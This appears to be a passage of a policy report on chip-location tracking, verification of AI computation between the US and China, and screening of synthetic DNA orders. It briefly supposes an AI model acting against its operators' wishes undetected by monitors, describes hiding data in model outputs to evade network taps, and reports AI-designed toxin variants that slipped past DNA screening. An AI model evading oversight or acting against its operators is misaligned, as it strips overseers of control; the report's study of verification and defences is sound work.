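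### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives did not put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

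The technical evidence mostly supports Foster. Nvidia's H100 already contains a unique secret key, which it uses to prove to customers that it is genuine and running approved software. A former Intel engineer told AI Frontiers that adding delay checks to the chip's built-in software would take little work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies also use pings to check which country their data is stored in. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres.

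But none of these systems has had to withstand a well-funded smuggler, so the association is right that the mandate is untested. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking could not work at scale. The bill does not need real-time tracking, because a weekly or monthly check would reveal most diversions. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary working for a Chinese one. Location checks therefore help against smuggling but not against the rental of chips in other countries.

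Sorting out false alarms could be harder than sending the pings. If two million exported chips had to answer a check every week and half a per cent failed because of repairs or network faults, there would be 10,000 false alarms a week. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the bill to require only ten more BIS staff, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. Chip companies and data centres would have to resolve nearly all the failures themselves. The June text gives them "reasonable time" to do so before they report a problem, and a smuggler could use that time to move the chips.

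### Licences, network limits and flexible devices

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or beside a chip that report or limit where or how people use it. Location checks are the mildest kind. Stronger kinds can restrict the chip itself, such as the "region locking" IAPS mentions, in which a chip stops working or exchanges data more slowly if nobody can confirm its location. Printer manufacturers already region-lock ink cartridges, and mobile networks can refuse service to a phone whose identity number is on a list of stolen handsets.

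An expiring licence would work without a location check. The manufacturer or a regulator would sign a short message permitting one particular chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. If the licence counted operations, the chip would not need a tamper-proof clock. An H100 at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations in 30 days, so a licence for that many would last at least that long. The owner could load the next licence by hand, so the chip would never have to connect to the internet.

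An expiring licence makes a smuggled chip less valuable even if nobody can recover it. Suppose a buyer in China expects to use a chip for five years. If the licence runs out after three months and the issuer refuses to renew it, the buyer gets a twentieth of that use and should pay far less for the chip. But the issuer has to learn that the chip is missing, or it will keep renewing the licence for a front company that passes the renewals on to the buyer.

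Limits on networking target large training runs, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly. One design would let each chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of, say, 64 others. A customer could still run finished models or train small ones, but could not easily combine many groups into a large cluster.

Nvidia's H800 had a simpler version of this limit, a slowed data link, but DeepSeek still used it to train its V3 model. Fixed groups of chips would be harder to work around than a moderately slower link, but researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so the limit may become less effective while the chips are still in use.

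Flexible devices would enforce rules that can be changed later. In these designs, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case, monitors the data going in and out, and runs a program that enforces agreed rules. If two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, the processors could add up the operations on all the connected chips and stop the run when it reached the cap. The processors would accept an update to the rule only if both governments had signed it. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and the chip would stop working.

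| Mechanism | Progress |
|---|---|
| Delay check | Companies use pings to check where data is stored; chip versions need secure software and landmarks |
| Owner's location monitoring | Nvidia has announced an optional tool |
| Slower data link | Sold in Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
| Expiring licence | Intel has sold server processors with features that a paid licence unlocks; for whole AI chips, a design |
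| Fixed networking group | A design |
| Flexible device | A design that combines existing parts, such as secure processors and tamper-evident cases |

More powerful designs are harder to secure. A government that captured one flexible device could spend years studying it, and might be able to exploit any weakness it found in every device of that model. The device also has to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted work, which requires checks on the computation itself.

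The June text would not make Commerce use any of these stronger mechanisms. It says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or physical changes to the hardware. But this wording does not clearly forbid them, and Commerce could consider "enhanced" mechanisms later.

### Who holds the data and who can switch off the chips

Opponents compare chip tracking with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials obtain the keys to messages it encrypted. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks do not decrypt anything. A delay check needs to reveal only the chip's identity and its response time, so the landmark receives no information about the model running on the chip or the people using it. The comparison fits a flexible device better, because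 that device has to examine the data passing through it.

CAIS Action Fund also says that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but that description predates the 2026 versions of the bill. The June text allows Commerce to keep its own record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and to make companies supply the information. Rehman would require Commerce to keep this record because it could help verify a future treaty.

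Such a record would reveal little about ordinary people but a great deal about foreign governments and companies. It would show where a country had concentrated its computing power, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Delay checks reveal less than satellite positioning because they are less precise. IAPS puts their accuracy at between about 10 and 1,000 km, enough in many places to identify the country but not the building. A landmark could report only whether the chip was outside the restricted countries, and the data centre could keep the exact address to itself.

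The power to switch off chips is a more serious concern than the power to locate them, because anyone who controls a chip's licence can make it useless. If an American company had to renew the licences of every AI chip in a foreign hospital system or bank, the US government could threaten to stop the renewals during a trade dispute. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences could issue them to smugglers, and a software fault could stop legitimate chips around the world. Requiring two governments to approve each rule change would reduce the danger of abuse by one of them, but either could then block an urgent repair.

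China has already treated the possibility of hidden controls as a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that kill switches would give hackers a target. The following month Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of advanced chips (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). The trackers were not built into the chips, but they gave foreign buyers another reason to doubt American assurances.

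Publishing the chip's location software would let buyers check that it did only what the manufacturer claimed, though they would still have to trust the hardware. Buyers may also accept tracking if they can't get the chips without it. IAPS argues that reliable checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. Under the June text, Commerce would have to consider looser controls for chips that have these checks. That offer is worth more while Nvidia's chips are much better than Huawei's. Commerce could waive the requirements if foreign rivals without such checks became a serious threat to American sales and other export controls had not solved the problem.

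## Verifying what AI data centres compute

Location checks do not show what an AI chip is computing. This matters less for export controls, which mainly restrict who can have the chips. But countries that already have chips might one day agree to limit their use, for example by testing powerful models before releasing them or by not training models above a certain size. Each country would want to know whether the others were complying.

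Inspectors can detect secret enrichment from specks of uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no such residue. Training (creating or changing a model) and inference (running a finished one) both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. A permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips, draw the same power and give off the same heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as difficult to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use if a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspectors.

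Inspectors therefore need evidence about the computation itself. That evidence includes a company's most valuable secrets, such as its models and training data, as well as its customers' conversations.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of AI chips. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that a model or its output came from the computation the operator described, and that it meets the agreed rules. For undeclared uses, they have to account for all the working time of known chips and look for hidden data centres.

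Accounting for chip time is like accounting for material at a plutonium plant. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can show what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, the other 200,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 278 chips running all month. The chips may have been idle or under repair during those hours, which a power meter can help check.

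Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months:

| Layer | How it works | What exists and what needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their own activity | Some features are already common; making them secure against states needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Commercial taps exist; versions that rivals can trust, and ways to analyse the data, need research |
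| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar readings show whether the declared work adds up | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and models of expected power use need work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

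In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance without the others. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the layers are not wholly independent, because taps and sensors both rely on guards to prevent tampering, and both probably need a separate group of trusted computers to analyse the results. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

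### One request through the retrofit design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from June, is the most detailed public plan for combining these technologies. It describes equipment that governments could add to existing data centres without waiting for new chips. In the design, a "verifier" checks whether a "prover" is complying with an agreement. If the agreement were between the United States and China, each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

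Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in a Chinese data centre to summarise a contract. The request travels along an optical fibre to a group of a few hundred chips, and the summary comes back the same way. An American-supplied network tap copies all the traffic on the fibre, including the request and the summary.

The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short code that anyone with the data can compute but nobody can turn back into the data. Changing one comma in the contract would produce a completely different hash. The tap sends only the hashes to the American verifier, so the contract stays in the data centre. The hashes act as cryptographic commitments, because if China later altered its records, they would no longer match the hashes.

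China also has to be sure that the American tap isn't sending anything else. A glass splitter gives China a copy of the tap's output, which China compares with hashes computed from its own records. Chinese equipment then forwards the hashes in batches, so the tap can't leak secrets through their timing. Another splitter lets the Americans check that nobody has changed the hashes on the way. Both sides can inspect the splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass.

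The Chinese operator stores the original data and records which hashes belong to which piece of work. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the contract request is among that data, the operator takes it to a sealed facility inside the data centre, together with the summary, the model, and details such as the chip type and software version.

At least three separate sets of computers in the facility check the request, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each set confirms that the data match the hash, then re-runs the request to see whether the declared model produces the same summary. Cankaya suggests that fast but untrusted chips could do the heavy calculation while a much simpler trusted device compares the answers. The fast chips would never receive the recorded answer, so they could not copy it.

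Software then checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the customer used it for a forbidden purpose. A result leaves the facility only if all the computers produce the same one. If the contract request passes, the verifier learns only that its hash passed. The operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce data that match the hash. If the re-run gives a different summary, or the computers' results differ, the two governments have to investigate.

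With this duplication, the two countries don't need a single computer that both trust. The need for electronics that both sides trust also hampered the sealed boxes for checking nuclear warheads. Cankaya notes that after three decades of work on such electronics, researchers have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that the sealed facility could instead be in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the verifier could keep its tests secret too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the test in advance could train the model to pass it. A few shared sites would be easier to guard than a sealed facility in every data centre, but confidential data would have to be sent to them.

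Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The paper's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up network traffic at that speed, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than security.

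### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't have to re-run everything, because it chooses what to check only after the prover has committed to its records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The same calculation also applied to random missile checks under New START. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of catching the prover (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The verifier could also run about 100 checks a day, which would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it within a month if the cheating continued at the same rate.

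The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. But a prover with more chips can hide the same violation in a smaller share of its records. Work that occupies 200 chips uses 0.1 per cent of the capacity of a 200,000-chip fleet, but only 0.01 per cent of a fleet of two million. Finding it in the larger fleet with the same confidence would take about 32,000 checks.

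Sampling is also poor at finding rare misuse. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. If one of those requests were for help with a weapon, the chance that 3,200 random checks would include it is about one in five million. The method is therefore much better at catching a secret training programme or large-scale misuse than a single dangerous conversation.

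These figures hold only if the re-run always exposes a false record. If it exposed only half of them, 3,200 checks would have an 80 per cent chance of success instead of 96.

### Computations that leave no record

The formula also assumes that the records are complete. A verifier can sample only the hashes it has received, just as nuclear inspectors can choose only from the sites on a government's list. If data can enter or leave the data centre without passing a tap, all 3,200 checks may pass while forbidden work continues.

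Cankaya and colleagues assume that the taps cover every connection and that guards and sensors prevent any other form of communication, such as hidden radio signals. They do not try to solve how to guard the building, which might contain hundreds of thousands of chips and belong to a government that wants to cheat.

Their taps would not directly reveal a computation that stayed inside the data centre. They are meant to stop the prover from getting the results out, which is easier when the results are large. A trained model can take up a terabyte, but the answer to a military question might fit in a sentence. The prover could also hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this could get a one-terabyte model out of a large data centre in under three days, unless the verifier could reproduce the answers exactly.

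Other checks could make secret work inside the data centre harder. Inspectors could fill a machine's spare memory with random data, then request pieces of it with too little time for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. If the machine returned the correct data in time, it would have little room for an undeclared model. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and the chips could do no other work during that time.

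None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre. A reader of the working paper pointed this out, and Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem the design did not address.

### Trusted hardware, re-running and proofs

*Trusted hardware* is the most widely available way to check a computation without revealing it. In "confidential computing", a processor seals off part of itself so that even its owner cannot see or alter the work inside. It then signs a statement identifying the code it ran. Nvidia's newer AI chips have this feature. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined each inspected code before it ran on their private data, without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined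 attack by the United States or China, the governments that an AI treaty would most need to bind.

Running everything inside trusted hardware can also be slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image-recognition model this way, and it took 31 times as long as normal. They then trained on ordinary chips, recording hashes as they went, and re-ran only selected pieces inside trusted hardware. For language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), recording the evidence made training 11 to 36 per cent slower.

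*Partial re-execution* can work without trusted hardware if several independent checkers repeat parts of the work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a company that trains models for others pays a deposit, which it loses if a committee repeats randomly chosen steps and gets a clearly different result. The system added 14.3 per cent computing overhead and caught every example of common shortcuts, such as skipping some training data. But most of the committee must be honest, and the system does not keep the data they examine private, so rival states would have to put the committee inside something like Cankaya's sealed facility.

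*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which inspired the warhead test, could remove the need for that facility. For AI, the prover's computer produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs typically add at least 1,000 times the original computation. The paper proposes checking only a few randomly chosen paths through the model, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. This method detects the use of a substantially different model, but it reveals some of the model's internal values, so it is not zero-knowledge.

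| Method | Measured cost | Secrecy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training inside trusted hardware | 31 times the normal time for a small image model | Good if nobody breaks the hardware | Trusted hardware is on sale, but doubtful against major states |
| Spot checks inside trusted hardware | Training 11–36% slower, plus the checks | Good if nobody breaks the hardware | Research prototype |
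| Spot checks by a committee | 14.3% more computing | The committee sees the data it checks | Research prototype |
| Checking a few paths through a model | Milliseconds per answer | Reveals part of the model | Research prototype |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | About 13 minutes on one chip to check 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) with a 13-billion-parameter model | Hides the parameters but usually not the model's structure | Research prototype |

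Sampling makes even the slowest method more practical. Thirty chips, a tiny share of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 3,200 full proofs a day at 13 minutes each. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, so the same audit would need about 300 chips, or 0.15 per cent of the fleet. This estimate is extrapolated from smaller models and applies only to inference.

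The measured overheads come from experiments in which a customer checks a cloud company, using language models that are small by current standards. None of the experiments tested verification between rival states. Cankaya prefers to re-run recorded computations in a sealed facility and replace this with proofs later, which seems reasonable for now. The facility needs a great deal of physical security, but governments know more about guarding a few server racks than about producing proofs for the largest models.

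### When honest results do not match

A re-run can give a different answer even if nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers as they go. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 101. AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together.

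Cankaya argues that the verifier can solve this problem for inference by recording those details and repeating the additions in the same order. The latest inference software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek already gives exactly repeatable results. A critic who commented on the working paper agreed about inference but argued that training is much harder to verify, because each step depends on the previous ones and a single unpredictable component can stop the results from matching. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on tests of finished models until researchers can verify training reliably.

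The experiments on training support the critic's caution. Su and colleagues accept small differences in results, and report that an earlier method which forces exact results added nearly five times as much computing overhead as theirs. But Jin and colleagues found that when they re-ran inference in a common low-precision number format, the permitted error was large enough for an attacker to exploit. Using twice as many bits per number made the errors at least 1,000 times smaller.

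If the tolerance is too strict, honest operators fail the checks. Su and colleagues' system wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time when the training settings stayed fixed. Even that rate would be too high for an arms control agreement. At 0.5 per cent, 3,200 checks of an honest country would produce about 16 false alarms. A country that misreported 0.1 per cent of its work would add only about three genuine alarms, and could blame them on whatever caused the false ones.

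Exact repetition would remove many of these alarms, but not those from software that judges whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Several readers of Cankaya's paper raised false alarms as an objection. A cheat would not have to avoid every check if the verifier had learned to ignore most alarms. Cankaya proposes that the two governments measure normal error rates before the agreement starts and settle in advance how an investigation would proceed, but leaves the procedure for later work. This may be the design's most serious gap, because the threat of punishment deters a government only if others can tell its violations from accidents.

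The system might also miss an AI model that acted against its operators' wishes through permitted channels, because the records of its activity would be accurate and the re-run would match them. One reader added that such a model might not care about being caught, so penalties might not deter it.

### The users' conversations

The retrofit design involves ordinary people much more directly than counting plutonium cans does. The prover has to keep the data that enter and leave the monitored chips for as long as the agreement requires, and for a chatbot this includes what its users type. If the sealed facility works, no foreign official reads any of it. But a government that wanted to monitor its own citizens could use this archive, and the treaty would give it a reason to insist that the archive be kept.

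Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large projects to avoid intruding on smaller ones. This would protect universities and small companies, but a popular chatbot may well run on thousands of chips, so verification would still cover its users. Narrower rules would protect privacy more. Software that checks only whether a data centre is training a new model does not need to judge why someone asked a question, but enforcing a ban on particular uses would require interpreting what people write.

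### What governments have agreed

Much of the political pressure for verification comes from inside the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools that would help "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the engineering company Amodo Design, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other. Amodo develops network taps, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

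In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator inside a company could probably check the waiting period from its records. A rival country would find this much harder, because it would have to show that a permitted model was not being used for a forbidden job. Cankaya considers such use of a permitted model the most difficult violation to detect.

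The two governments have moved more slowly. China announced an AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold AI talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

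On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and the plans reported before the November talks included no data centre inspections or limits on training.

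An incident channel also depends on each government choosing to report its own problems. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel can still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles.

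Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad promises about AI into specific claims that the other side can check. It compares verification based on oversight, proofs and computing infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop methods both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything, and according to it the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Harack expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If a crisis pushed the two governments into an agreement before then, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, chip counts, informants and spies.

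## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Agreements between governments do little to stop a small group, or one trained biologist, from making a dangerous virus. The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, and the Australia Group's lists of pathogens and equipment restrict exports, not domestic sales. But someone who wants to build a virus without a natural sample usually has to buy DNA, and the company that makes it can check the order before filling it.

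DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as A, C, G and T. Companies build chains to order from a text file and post them to laboratories, which use them to develop vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. In 2002 scientists in New York used DNA ordered this way to make infectious poliovirus without starting from a live sample. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from an American think tank, that work cost $300,000, and equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000.

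The necessary skill has not become accessible as quickly. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), some specialists believe that ordering DNA is only the first step of a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

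The IFP guide compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places where governments could intervene, including sales of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order shows both who is buying and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's purpose. The trade is also fairly concentrated, with only about 200 companies worldwide making gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union.

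### From order to delivery

Suppose a university virologist orders a viral gene from a DNA synthesis company to test a vaccine. The company first confirms who the customer is and where they work, and checks the name against sanctions lists. Its software then compares the order with databases of pathogens and toxins. Different DNA sequences can carry instructions for the same protein, so the software compares the protein as well as the DNA, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

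If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", the software flags the order and a scientist at the company checks whether the gene is harmless. If it isn't, the company asks why the customer needs it, and may look for the customer's earlier publications or approval from the university's biosafety office. The company then either delivers the DNA or refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

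*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the software check as a rule-out test, meant to establish that an order is harmless. The software can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who wants the same gene, so companies also check the customer.

### False alarms

Screening software is good at recognising known hazards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97 per cent of the whole set correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Some disagreements arose because developers define a sequence of concern differently. For example, they may differ on whether to include the many genes in a regulated bacterium that do no harm by themselves.

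Even a small error rate produces many false alarms for each real attacker, because attackers are so rare. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, put the number of people who have tried to produce malicious proteins at "close to zero". Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, one of whom is malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Staff then have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people to find one attacker.

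Investigations also cost money. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. The 1,000 false alarms would cost about $14,000 with human reviewers or $1,200 with AI assistance. These sums are small, but DNA is sold on thin margins, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening. Companies also have little financial incentive to screen, because they pay the whole cost and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

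### Comparing an order with a secret list

Many customers do not want an outside screening service to see their orders, which may reveal an unpublished drug or vaccine. The service also has reason to keep its list of hazardous sequences secret, since the complete list could help an attacker. SecureDNA, an open-source system designed by biologists and cryptographers, checks orders against the list without revealing the orders to the service or the list to the customer.

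The DNA company's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number. It scrambles the number with a random secret and sends the result to a group of key servers. The servers scramble it again with a key that no single server holds in full, and send it back. The company's computer then removes its own scrambling, leaving the number scrambled only by the servers' key. The hazard database stores dangerous pieces in the same form, so it can check whether any entry matches the scrambled number.

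Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a piece of DNA becomes the number 3 and the company chooses 2 as its secret. It sends the servers 3² = 9. Their key is 5, so they return 9⁵ = 59,049. The company takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵, the same result the servers would have produced from the original 3. The servers received only the 9, and the company never learned the key. If the database contains 243, the piece is on the list. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so the real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which finding the secrets would take impractically long.

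The company learns that an order matches but cannot copy the list. It could try to reconstruct the list by submitting a huge number of guesses, so SecureDNA issues certificates to DNA companies and machines, limits their queries and watches for unusual patterns of matches. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) also describes exemption tokens, which let a laboratory order hazards that its biosafety authority has approved. An independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found weaknesses in how the system's parts authenticate one another.

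This secrecy applies only to the screening service. The manufacturer has to read the sequence to make it, and knows who is paying. Under a new American policy, certified suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and both they and the screening services must report suspicious orders. A service that cannot read an order could report little more than the match, so investigators would have to ask the manufacturer for the rest. The suppliers' records reveal what biologists and their employers are working on, but very little about anyone else.

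### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software detects hazards by their resemblance to known ones. AI design programs can now propose proteins with a shape like a natural protein's but a quite different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues from Microsoft, DNA companies and screening developers tested whether the software would still detect such proteins. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

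The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the AI-designed variants. One tool caught only about 23 per cent of the variants, according to Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025). The researchers warned the developers, most of whom updated their software.

| Test | Share of variants flagged |
|---|---|
| One tool before the update | About 23% |
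| Average of the tools after the update, all variants | 72% |
| Average after the update, variants most likely to work | 97% |

The first two figures cannot be compared directly as before and after, because one describes a single tool and the other is an average. The 97 per cent figure, from the team's preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, matters most for safety because variants that do not work pose no threat. But the researchers used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work, so the true detection rate for working proteins could be higher or lower.

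In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four updated tools on fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 letters. The third missed many short fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that the design programs tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software.

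The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design programs improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. Developers have started work on such software, but none is ready for use.

### Which companies screen

Better screening software helps only if companies use it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies founded in 2009, promise to screen both orders and customers. They account for most of the market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but many smaller companies never joined.

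Epstein and colleagues describe a test in which researchers ordered potentially dangerous DNA from 38 companies, and 36 supplied it, including 12 IGSC members. The industry disputed the test's design. Companies may lawfully send hazardous DNA to customers they have good reason to trust, so the result does not mean that an attacker would succeed 95 per cent of the time. IFP reports that several unpublished studies involving industry and government also found screening inadequate. Outsiders cannot check those studies, but the tested companies' participation makes the conclusion more credible.

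IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen, and that 90 per cent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If a buyer picked a supplier at random, and each one that screened caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, the chance of detection would be

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

If only 20 per cent of suppliers screened orders, the figure would be 18 per cent. In IFP's own model, which also allows for deterrence and repeated attempts, screening achieves little at low coverage, but its effectiveness rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers take part.

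All of this depends on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police track stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it. The comparison is imperfect because a company cannot recall DNA that someone has already copied, whereas police can recover a stolen car. Still, even an attacker who does not fear prison has reason to avoid an order that could expose the plot before the attack.

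Certifying suppliers that screen orders conflicts with keeping secret which suppliers screen. A scientist who must buy from certified suppliers has to know which ones they are, and anyone else can find out too. A law requiring every supplier in a country to screen avoids this problem, because a buyer there has to assume that all of them do.

### Split orders and desktop machines

A DNA supplier sees only its own orders, so if a customer splits a purchase among several suppliers, each order may look harmless. Short pieces of DNA are also hard to judge because they contain less information and many occur in harmless organisms. In *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* (2026), Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues propose examining all the pieces in an order together and comparing them with other orders to see how much of a dangerous gene or genome they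 cover.

To compare orders, companies would have to share data they want to keep secret from competitors. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. It would have caught more orders split between suppliers than any one company could, but it would also have learned much more about legitimate research. Cryptographic matching like SecureDNA's might reveal less of this information, though investigators would still need to identify the customer once they found a pattern.

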